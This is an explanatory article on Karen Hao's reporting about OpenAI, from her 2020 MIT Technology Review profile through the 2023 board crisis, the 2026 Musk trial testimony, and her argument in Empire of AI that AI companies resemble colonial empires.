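# Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI, from MIT Technology Review to Empire of AI

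## The 2020 profile of OpenAI and how it was received

Karen Hao is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence and is best known for her work on OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. She spent three days in its office in August 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. The resulting article, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020), ran in MIT Technology Review, and The Nation (2025) calls it the first major profile of the organization. Hao later covered the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and wrote the bestseller *Empire of AI* (2025), in which she compares the largest AI companies to colonial empires. Her later work builds on a complaint she first made in the 2020 article, that OpenAI told the public one thing about itself and did another.

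Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT in 2015 and worked as an engineer at a startup before becoming a journalist. She was a technology reporter and data scientist at Quartz in 2017 and 2018, then spent four years at MIT Technology Review, where she became senior editor for AI. In 2022 she joined The Wall Street Journal to cover Chinese technology from Hong Kong. She left in 2023 and wrote for The Atlantic over the next year or so. She now freelances, co-hosts the BBC podcast *The Interface*, and co-created a Pulitzer Center program that has trained thousands of journalists to report on AI.

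### OpenAI in 2019

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. It announced that funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders made this openness conditional on safety. In the press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, they said they wanted AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "possible".

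The laboratory's goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed definition, but OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic test doesn't specify which jobs count or who would measure performance. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from the early days that every employee would define AGI differently. She also said that the term "is not actually defined", which is fair about the field but too strong for OpenAI, since it had put a definition in writing. Still, a definition this loose would not have settled many arguments inside the company.

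The Charter commits OpenAI to AGI that benefits all of humanity. It also contains an unusual promise: if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the same document OpenAI warned that it would need "substantial resources", and that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Both warnings bear on what Hao went on to report. (OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, which, according to Index.vn, put far less emphasis on AGI.)

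To raise these resources, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing structure suited both the fundraising and the mission. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the new company, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could pay out up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI added that it would concentrate on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. This structure lasted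 until OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Four months after the March announcement, OpenAI (2019) reported that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI unveiled it in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the next nine months. OpenAI called this a staged release, which Fortune (2025) describes as putting a model out in steps and evaluating it along the way. Many researchers thought OpenAI was being cautious for publicity.

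### What Hao reported, and on what evidence

Hao arrived at OpenAI's office on 7 August 2019, about two weeks after the Microsoft announcement. She described the visit in *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review piece taken from her book. In an early interview she pressed Brockman and Sutskever on why anyone should spend billions on AGI in particular, and Brockman cited climate change and medicine as problems that might need it.

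Hao spent three days at OpenAI at its invitation, but she did much of her reporting elsewhere. She also drew on internal documents and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the organization, and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees would talk only anonymously because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation.

Hao opened the piece with an annual staff vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half of the employees bet on some time within 15 years. She noted that the estimates varied widely and that people mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond, so it is better evidence about the culture than about the technology. OpenAI took its Charter more seriously, tying pay partly to how well employees had absorbed it, and Brockman recited it to her "like scripture". Other journalists focused on this detail. The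 Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) ran under the remark that the Charter had taken on a quasi-religious quality.

Hao reported that OpenAI made employees sign non-disclosure agreements, forbade them to talk to the press and kept some research quiet even within the company. Her sources described an unannounced project to train one system on text, images and other data with very large amounts of computing power. She also watched Miles Brundage of the policy team discuss how to present the GPT-2 release as a success story, a scene that Vice used three years later in *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not to Be*. She reported that Altman had told staff privately that OpenAI needed to make money to do research.

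The evidence for these findings varies in strength. Hao observed the policy meeting herself and had documents for the pay scheme. The change of legal form and Microsoft's investment were public. Her account of the unannounced project relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI released models that combined text and images within a year, which fits what they told her.

Hao's central claim was that OpenAI had allowed "a fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" to wear away its founding ideals. Insiders' testimony makes this causal claim plausible, but it can't rule out OpenAI's own explanation, that its leaders had learned more about what AGI would cost and how dangerous it might be. Hao also called the company "obsessed" with secrecy and its image, which was her own judgment of what she had heard.

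In 2024, while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a January 2016 email in which Sutskever told the other founders that the "open" in the name meant sharing the benefits of AI, and that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as the technology advanced. Musk agreed. The founders were therefore privately planning to be less open within a month of promising the opposite at the launch, and well before Microsoft invested or money ran short. The email seems to strengthen Hao's charge that OpenAI's public words and private conduct did not match, but somewhat weaken her account of ideals eroding under pressure, because at least one of those ideals was provisional from the start.

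The New Yorker has since made a harsher version of Hao's case. Its April 2026 investigation drew on memos that Sutskever compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the magazine argued that the company systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, which is a reason to treat his recollections with some caution, though this applies less to notes he took at the time.

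### The reactions

Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, responded on Twitter within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI should be more open, that every organization developing advanced AI, including Tesla, should be regulated, and that his confidence in Amodei, then research director, "for safety is not high". Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* highlighted the remark about Amodei. Musk's comments drew attention to the profile but added no evidence. He said he had very limited insight into the company by then, and four years earlier he had endorsed the plan to share less science.

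*OpenAI Under Fire*, published in the AI newsletter The Batch, was milder. It welcomed a good return for OpenAI's employees and investors, given the breakthroughs they had produced, but called for more openness and less hype from every AI organization. It also relayed the criticism that capping profits at 100 times the investment might work as an advertisement, by encouraging investors to imagine returns of that size.

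The sharpest argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its members had reason to take the profile personally, since Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the movement, sat on OpenAI's board. The thread "Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature" began with hostile reactions. One participant approvingly quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American AI society who had himself criticized OpenAI, as saying that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another accused Hao of stabbing the company in the back and said nobody should trust her again.

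Others in the thread disagreed, and their replies look better in hindsight. One commenter granted that the tone was more accusing than the content but thought two of the criticisms reasonable. The commenter argued that a lab called OpenAI should expect people to want openness, whatever its Charter says, because most of them will never read it. The commenter also thought OpenAI's announcements overreached, citing the Microsoft statement, which described a computing platform that "will scale to AGI" with no "we hope" or "we will attempt". Someone else objected that the whole field hypes its results, which is true but doesn't excuse OpenAI. Another participant was bothered less by the secrecy than by Hao's description of people who worked long hours and treated their research as an identity, which seemed to that participant likely to lead to burnout.

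The hostile comments dispute little of what Hao reported, and nobody in the exchange showed that she had a fact wrong. Kambhampati complained that the facts did not justify the tone, which is a fair point to argue over.

Altman's response became public only with Hao's 2025 account. According to that account, he told staff in a message after the article was published that it was clearly bad for the company, but not a catastrophe. He accepted as fair her criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but proposed to address it through better messaging. He defended the new structure and tighter confidentiality as adaptations that served the mission. He was most worried that someone had leaked internal documents, and he told staff that the company was already investigating. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years.

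### The case for the course OpenAI took

OpenAI's best defense starts with how little money the nonprofit raised. By OpenAI's own count, it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, about $135 million in total, compared with the $1 billion announced in 2015. Meanwhile, the field's most impressive results were coming from scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data, and the cost was rising quickly. Brockman and Sutskever presented the capped-profit company in *The OpenAI Mission* as the way to raise the capital.

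The argument also depends on a premise in OpenAI's Charter, that a laboratory has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out because advocacy alone will not be enough. If that is right, most of the rest follows. Frontier research costs billions of dollars, which donors were not offering, and investors who do offer that much want a return. Capping that return and keeping a nonprofit board in charge is then a serious attempt to stop the investors from taking over. Doubt about a pure nonprofit also predated OpenAI's launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records a November 2015 email in which Musk told Altman that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

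Hao answers part of this in the profile. She reported the leadership's view that OpenAI had no wealthy patron to fall back on, and contrasted it with the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which relied on money from the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The comparison supports much of OpenAI's case, since it implies that a laboratory without such a fortune must find its money elsewhere. But Hao wrote that OpenAI faced the trade-off not only because it wasn't rich but also because it had made a strategic choice to try to reach AGI first. She traced the hype, the secrecy and the heavy spending on computing power to that choice, and added that OpenAI favored the computing-heavy route because it seemed the fastest way to AGI, not because it was seen as the only one. On that reading, OpenAI partly created its own need for billions. Hao did not show that a slower laboratory could still have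 influenced how AGI turned out, which the Charter denies.

Her point about the pull of revenue was stronger. In March 2019 OpenAI had said it would not focus on commercial products. In June 2020, four months after the profile appeared, it began selling access to its next language model, GPT-3. By the end of that year Brockman was praising the product as "immediately commercially valuable" in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020).

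In the same interview, Brockman also defended OpenAI by arguing that some results are too risky to publish. "There's no undo button for open source," he said of GPT-2. By 2025 Brundage had left OpenAI and was accusing it of rewriting the history of its own caution, Fortune reported, but he still defended the staged release. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody could have known that in February, and finding out meant delaying the release by nine months, though critics could take the result as proof that the fuss had been unnecessary.

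This argument applies to only part of what Hao found. A model's danger is a good reason to hold it back, but a much weaker reason to forbid employees to talk to reporters or to manage how outsiders would remember the GPT-2 release. A company guarding its lead over DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would also have kept its next project quiet. Hao attributed the secrecy to this race, but the profile offers little evidence to distinguish that motive from concern about danger.

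## What Hao reported about the 2023 board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors voted him out: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Brockman, the board's chair, knew nothing of the plan and quit the company the same day.

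The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) reports that she soon moved to rehire Altman. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI according to Fortune (2024), offered Altman and Brockman jobs. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking for the two men's return. Altman was back within five days. OpenAI announced a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat.

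### Hao's two accounts

Hao had already started work on her book when the board fired Altman, so she had sources inside the company. She and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic on 19 November, before Altman returned as CEO. They had interviewed ten current and former employees and traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier.

A few days later, Hao explained the reasoning to Hendrix in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023). She said some people had joined OpenAI to build products, and others because they believed the nonprofit could halt commercialization if it became dangerous. ChatGPT drove these groups apart. The commercial camp saw a hit and wanted to launch more products. The other camp, which feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and wanted to slow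 down. Altman and Brockman sided with the product builders, while Sutskever increasingly shared the other camp's fears.

Many readers took this as the reason for the dismissal. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) wrote that the article strongly supported the theory of a clash between speed to market and safety. Hao was more careful, telling Hendrix on 22 November that outsiders had "absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman. She didn't know whether Sutskever had led the move or merely delivered the message, or who was behind the leaks to the press. The 2023 article was therefore good evidence that the company was divided, but much weaker evidence of why four directors fired Altman.

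By May 2025, when The Atlantic published an article adapted from *Empire of AI*, Hao had interviewed more than 90 current and former employees, including executives. This time she focused on Altman's conduct. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces extracts in which Sutskever tells three directors that he doesn't think Altman is "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Hao reported that Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". The board had also found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Fortune (2025) also cites Hao's reporting on Murati, and names Murati and Sutskever among the executives who questioned whether Altman was suited to lead.

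The change depended a good deal on who was willing to talk. In 2023 Hao had ten employees as sources and two days to report. Over the next 18 months she reached executives, and some of the directors who had fired Altman began to explain their decision in public. Toner said in 2024 that after years of problems all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a separate insider account, taken from her own book. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes it as a story of accusations and shifting alliances.

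Hao's 2023 article treated safety mostly as a dispute between two camps about pace. Safety was still part of her account in the 2025 article, but now as the reason Altman's honesty mattered. She reported that Sutskever thought Altman's behavior was slowing research and eroding any chance of sound safety decisions.

### Why the board acted

Some of the best evidence came from Musk's lawsuit, which reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May. The jurors did not have to decide why the board had dismissed Altman, but a magistrate had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant, so lawyers questioned several participants under oath.

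One explanation of the crisis is a dispute over safety and speed, in which the directors put the mission ahead of revenue, as OpenAI's nonprofit structure was meant to let them do. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Directors who learn of their company's most important product this way can hardly control how fast it releases the next one. By 2023, Sutskever was spending half his time on safety. He also described a meeting after Altman's dismissal at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, and she seems to have sincerely put the mission above the company.

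OpenAI rejects this explanation. Its new board set up a committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI said that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, and the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the company attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or its finances. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor called it "simply a breakdown in trust" but added that the old board had acted in good faith.

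This directly denies the reading many people took from Hao's 2023 article. It calls for some caution, because OpenAI published only a summary of the report, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. (Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but could not judge the investigation.) The denial is also narrow, since a director may have no complaint about any existing product and still doubt that the chief executive will tell the truth about future ones.

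The evidence is most direct for a loss of trust in Altman's honesty. Before the vote, Sutskever sent the other three directors a 52-page memo, most likely at D'Angelo's request. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, Sutskever confirmed that he had held this view at the time and had thought the right response was "termination". He had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever now runs a competing company, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to be lenient toward it.

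Other witnesses described similar conduct. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman denied being dishonest.

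Much of this case came from one person, which weakens it. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had written that the startup incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he had heard this only from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He said it "didn't occur" to him to check this and several other claims with the people concerned, and that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati is also a difficult witness to rely on, because she supplied material against Altman and then worked to bring him back. Field (2026) concluded in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her messages from the time mostly make her own story more confusing.

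Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and that a series of departures had produced one. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her from the board. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

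The weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to draw out Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Axios reported that the trial confirmed the merger talks. They took place after the vote, and Sutskever did not know which side had made the approach, so they don't settle whether a rival's friends nearly captured the company, as that questioning suggested. His long wait for a sympathetic board doesn't settle much either, since someone who honestly distrusted Altman would also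 have waited for directors prepared to listen.

These explanations are more compatible than they first appear. The directors gave distrust as their reason, and even OpenAI's review concluded that trust had broken down. The directors' fears about AGI made that distrust seem intolerable, and the changes on the board gave them the votes to act. The 2023 article described those fears well but could not show how they had led to a dismissal.

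### How Hao's version compares with the later evidence

Court testimony most clearly confirms Hao's reporting on Sutskever. In 2023 Hao could not say whether he had started the move against Altman. By 2025 she reported that he was near the center of it, and Toner has since testified that the process began when he approached her with serious concerns. Hao also reported that Sutskever begged the other directors to reconsider once OpenAI seemed likely to collapse. He told the court that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company.

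The evidence on safety reviews is more mixed. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. This supports Hao's report that he was "seemingly" trying to get around safety processes. But Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one, so Hao was sensible to qualify her claim.

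The testimony fits Hao's first account less well on timing. If Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year by November 2023, his doubts began around the time ChatGPT was released, or possibly earlier. ChatGPT's success therefore can't have been the main source of those doubts, though it may have raised the stakes. Hao had allowed for some of this when she told Hendrix that there had always been drama at OpenAI and that ChatGPT brought it to a tipping point.

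Part of the memo covers earlier events, from before the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Sutskever wrote that Altman had pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati, which he had heard from Murati too. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

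The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 added Dario Amodei's own notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, spoke to more than 100 people and described the contents of Amodei's and Sutskever's papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Marantz said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no smoking gun, only many small episodes that added up. Farrow and Marantz also quoted Sutskever's remark about the finger on the button, though they may have got it from the same people as Hao.

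Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's leaders had once considered a plan to have world powers, including China and Russia, bid against one another for its technology, and that some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI said the plan was one of many ideas and never went ahead. The reporters also included a milder view of Altman. He told them that he had a deep-rooted tendency to please people, and some of his critics attributed his conflicting promises only to bad management. Farrow did not find him especially Machiavellian. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he praised the work of Hao and Hagey but said that nobody yet definitively understood the affair.

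Hao's account relies on unnamed sources at several points, especially where she describes what Sutskever was thinking. She names his former teacher, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as a source for Sutskever's belief that AGI was imminent, but for his loss of faith in Altman she cites people "familiar with his thinking". Her best-known anecdote, in which Sutskever tells new researchers that OpenAI will build a bunker before it releases AGI, comes from an unnamed researcher who was in the room. Two other unnamed people told her that he often spoke of such a bunker.

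When a lawyer read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's article, Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a more favorable board but denied that he had expected employees to cheer Altman's removal. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Since Hagey's sources were wrong about what he expected, Hao's descriptions of his state of mind also deserve caution.

Hao saw the trial as a vindication. In a London interview a few days after it ended, reposted in Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), she said she was glad that so much of what she had found had come out in court. The testimony supports her account of Sutskever and Murati's distrust of Altman. Musk's defeat doesn't count against her reporting, because he was making a different claim.

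Hao told Hendrix that whether Altman stayed or went mattered less than the fact that almost everyone else in the world had no say. In 2025 she again described a power struggle among "a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites". Her argument never depended on Altman's honesty. Hundreds of employees helped reverse the board's decision, so the group with influence was somewhat larger than she suggests. But by her own account some of them feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars, and nobody outside OpenAI and its investors had a comparable way to influence the result.

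## The argument that AI companies are empires, and the replies

For *Empire of AI*, Hao conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. They included more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff and about 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data contractor Scale AI, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). Altman would not talk to her. OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at the company's headquarters, then withdrew the invitation, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). Hao therefore had to reconstruct the leaders' reasoning mostly from documents and their colleagues' accounts.

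The book drew mostly favorable reviews and won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. Altman criticized it on social media.

### From "AI colonialism" to empire

Hao did not set out to write about OpenAI. From 2019, while reporting for MIT Technology Review, she kept finding companies from rich countries that went to poorer ones for cheap labor or data with weaker legal protection. In South Africa, for example, facial recognition firms were collecting images of Black faces while critics were attacking the industry for its errors on dark skin.

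She turned these cases into a four-part series on "AI colonialism" for MIT Technology Review in April 2022. In the introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), she credited earlier scholarship that had made the comparison, particularly the book *The Costs of Connection*, which proposed the idea of "data colonialism". The series covered surveillance in South Africa and data labeling in Venezuela, where people were paid to sort and describe the material that AI models learn from. It then covered resistance by ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and a Māori radio station in New Zealand.

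Hao argued that the AI industry enriched the powerful at the expense of the poor, but by subtler means than colonial empires had used. She wrote that the industry neither seized land as the conquistadors had nor relied on mass slavery, and that saying it was repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas.

De Haro reports in *How AI Companies Became Empires* that Hao was already considering a book on this theme when ChatGPT appeared, and that she then decided to tell the story through OpenAI. In 2022 she had described the whole industry as an empire, but in the book she describes each company as a separate one. She told Hendrix that rivalry was central to how European empires justified themselves, since each could say it had to grow because the others were worse.

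### The four parallels

Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that colonial powers "seized and extracted resources that were not their own". She thinks AI companies do the same with the land, energy and water that data centers need, with the work of writers and artists, and with personal data, such as old photographs that people put on Flickr without imagining that a company would use them to train an image generator. She told The Diplomat (2025) that she also objects to companies making the rules and treating whatever they can collect as theirs to use. Dessewffy notes in *Too early to tell*, a long and partly critical review, that such taking is not necessarily illegal. Hao gave one of her fullest accounts of the thesis to The Intercept (2026), which is suing OpenAI over its training data.

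Empires also grew rich on labor they paid for badly or not at all. Hao's main examples are the data labelers she met in Kenya and those she interviewed about work in Venezuela, some of whom earned a few dollars a day. She adds that the finished product is meant to replace workers, and cites the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. She told Culver (2026), in *Age of the tech empires*, that AI therefore erodes workers' rights "on the way in and on the way out". The definition is good evidence that OpenAI wants to automate a lot of work. But a company could pursue that goal and still pay its data labelers well, so Hao has to prove the two charges separately.

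Her third parallel is control over knowledge. Most AI researchers now work for the companies or take their money, and Hao says this has distorted what the field studies. Her main historical example is the contest between symbolists, who wanted to program knowledge into machines, and connectionists, who wanted machines to learn from data. In 2012 three connectionists showed that neural networks could recognize images more accurately than earlier methods. Google bought their company, investment grew rapidly, and graduate students stopped studying the symbolic approach. Hao's example shows how commercial money can narrow a field, though by her own account the connectionists attracted that money because their method worked better.

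She also says that companies actively censor inconvenient research. Dessewffy describes a milder process, in which some researchers have far more access and visibility than others. Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, conceded in December 2026 that laboratories rarely share data on how their models improve in training.

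The last parallel is the civilizing mission. Each company presents itself as a good empire that will bring progress to everyone, provided it beats an evil one. OpenAI first treated Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now mostly names China. In March 2026 Hao still called the American-Chinese arms race possibly misleading and politically driven, according to The Diary Of CEO's *AI Whistleblower* (2026). When she wrote about Kenyan data labelers for The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI replied, as she recalls it, that the work was necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity, and she wondered whom the company counted as humanity.

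### AGI as a faith

The mission depends on AGI, which Hao called "a faith-based idea" in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. She argues that because scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, nobody can say when a machine has matched it, and executives can define AGI to suit their listeners. She says Altman promises consumers a wonderful digital assistant and Congress an end to cancer and poverty. She also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could bring in $100 billion.

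Hao means the religious comparison fairly literally. People in the industry call themselves AGI believers, and Deck notes that the book describes two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence. Hao accepts that many believers are sincere, but she cannot tell whether Altman is sincere or merely finds the belief useful.

In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), Hao talks about several such movements. "Boomers" expect AGI to solve humanity's problems and "doomers" fear it will kill everyone, but both are convinced that it is possible and would change everything. The two camps have common origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, introduced DeepMind's founders to the financier Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, according to Arc. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts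 that Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly before co-founding OpenAI, and that Dario Amodei was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped to spread. Altman once joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

### What Hao would build instead

Hao supports some kinds of AI. She compares the word "AI" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets, and says the companies advertise the benefits of bicycles while building rockets. She wants small systems for particular tasks, and wants the people they affect to help design and govern them. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she pointed to the nonprofit Climate Change AI, which has documented uses such as making power grids more resilient and reducing the energy buildings need.

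Another of her examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. The choice is awkward because AlphaFold came from Google's DeepMind, which was pursuing AGI before OpenAI existed. So a specialized system that is fairly cheap to train can still depend on the wealth of what Hao calls an empire.

Her best example is Te Hiku Media, the Māori station from her 2022 series. British colonization had nearly destroyed the Māori language. According to Hickey (2022), 90 percent of Māori schoolchildren spoke it in 1913 and only 12 percent in 1985. The station had decades of recordings that learners could use, but few fluent speakers had time to transcribe them. Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, the couple who run it, consulted the community throughout about whether it wanted a speech-recognition tool and how it should work. They then asked people for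 recordings and collected 310 hours of speech matched with text in ten days.

They trained their models on a computer bought at half price, as Hao described in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), and refused to give the data to large technology companies. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that the tool transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. The project still relied partly on the industry, since the station used software from the chipmaker Nvidia, as Lee notes in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on the company's own blog. But the community decided what to build and kept control of its data, which is most of what Hao asks for.

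### A vague goal and measurable progress

Hao is right that a vague goal is a problem. If OpenAI can change what AGI means, outsiders will struggle to hold it to the promises in its Charter. But the Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, so nobody has to settle what intelligence is before applying the definition.

Whether AI is becoming more capable is a separate question, which researchers can study without defining AGI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

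The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the field's most famous open problem. The same month the startup Physical Superintelligence used a system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

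Some of Hao's statements now look out of date. In the interview with Culver, published in February 2026, she called the technology "pretty limited" in the tasks it could help with. Her worry about errors in law and medicine holds up better, because a computer can check a formal proof but has no comparable way to check a diagnosis. She also often cites a 2025 survey in which about 75 percent of AI researchers did not think the field was on the path to AGI, but they answered before the results of 2026. She told The Intercept simply that the respondents were AI researchers, and told Scientific American that they were long-standing researchers who were not in the industry's pocket.

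Dessewffy complains that Hao never seriously assesses whether AGI is plausible, so people who expect it tend to look naive or manipulative. This seems to me the weakest part of Hao's case.

### Whether scaling is a choice

Hao told The Intercept that the present scale of AI is "totally technically unnecessary". In her account, OpenAI scaled up techniques that others had invented and started a race that its rivals felt they had to join. Dessewffy reads the book as describing choices that gradually became constraints. That seems right, and it means that one company could not easily reverse those choices alone.

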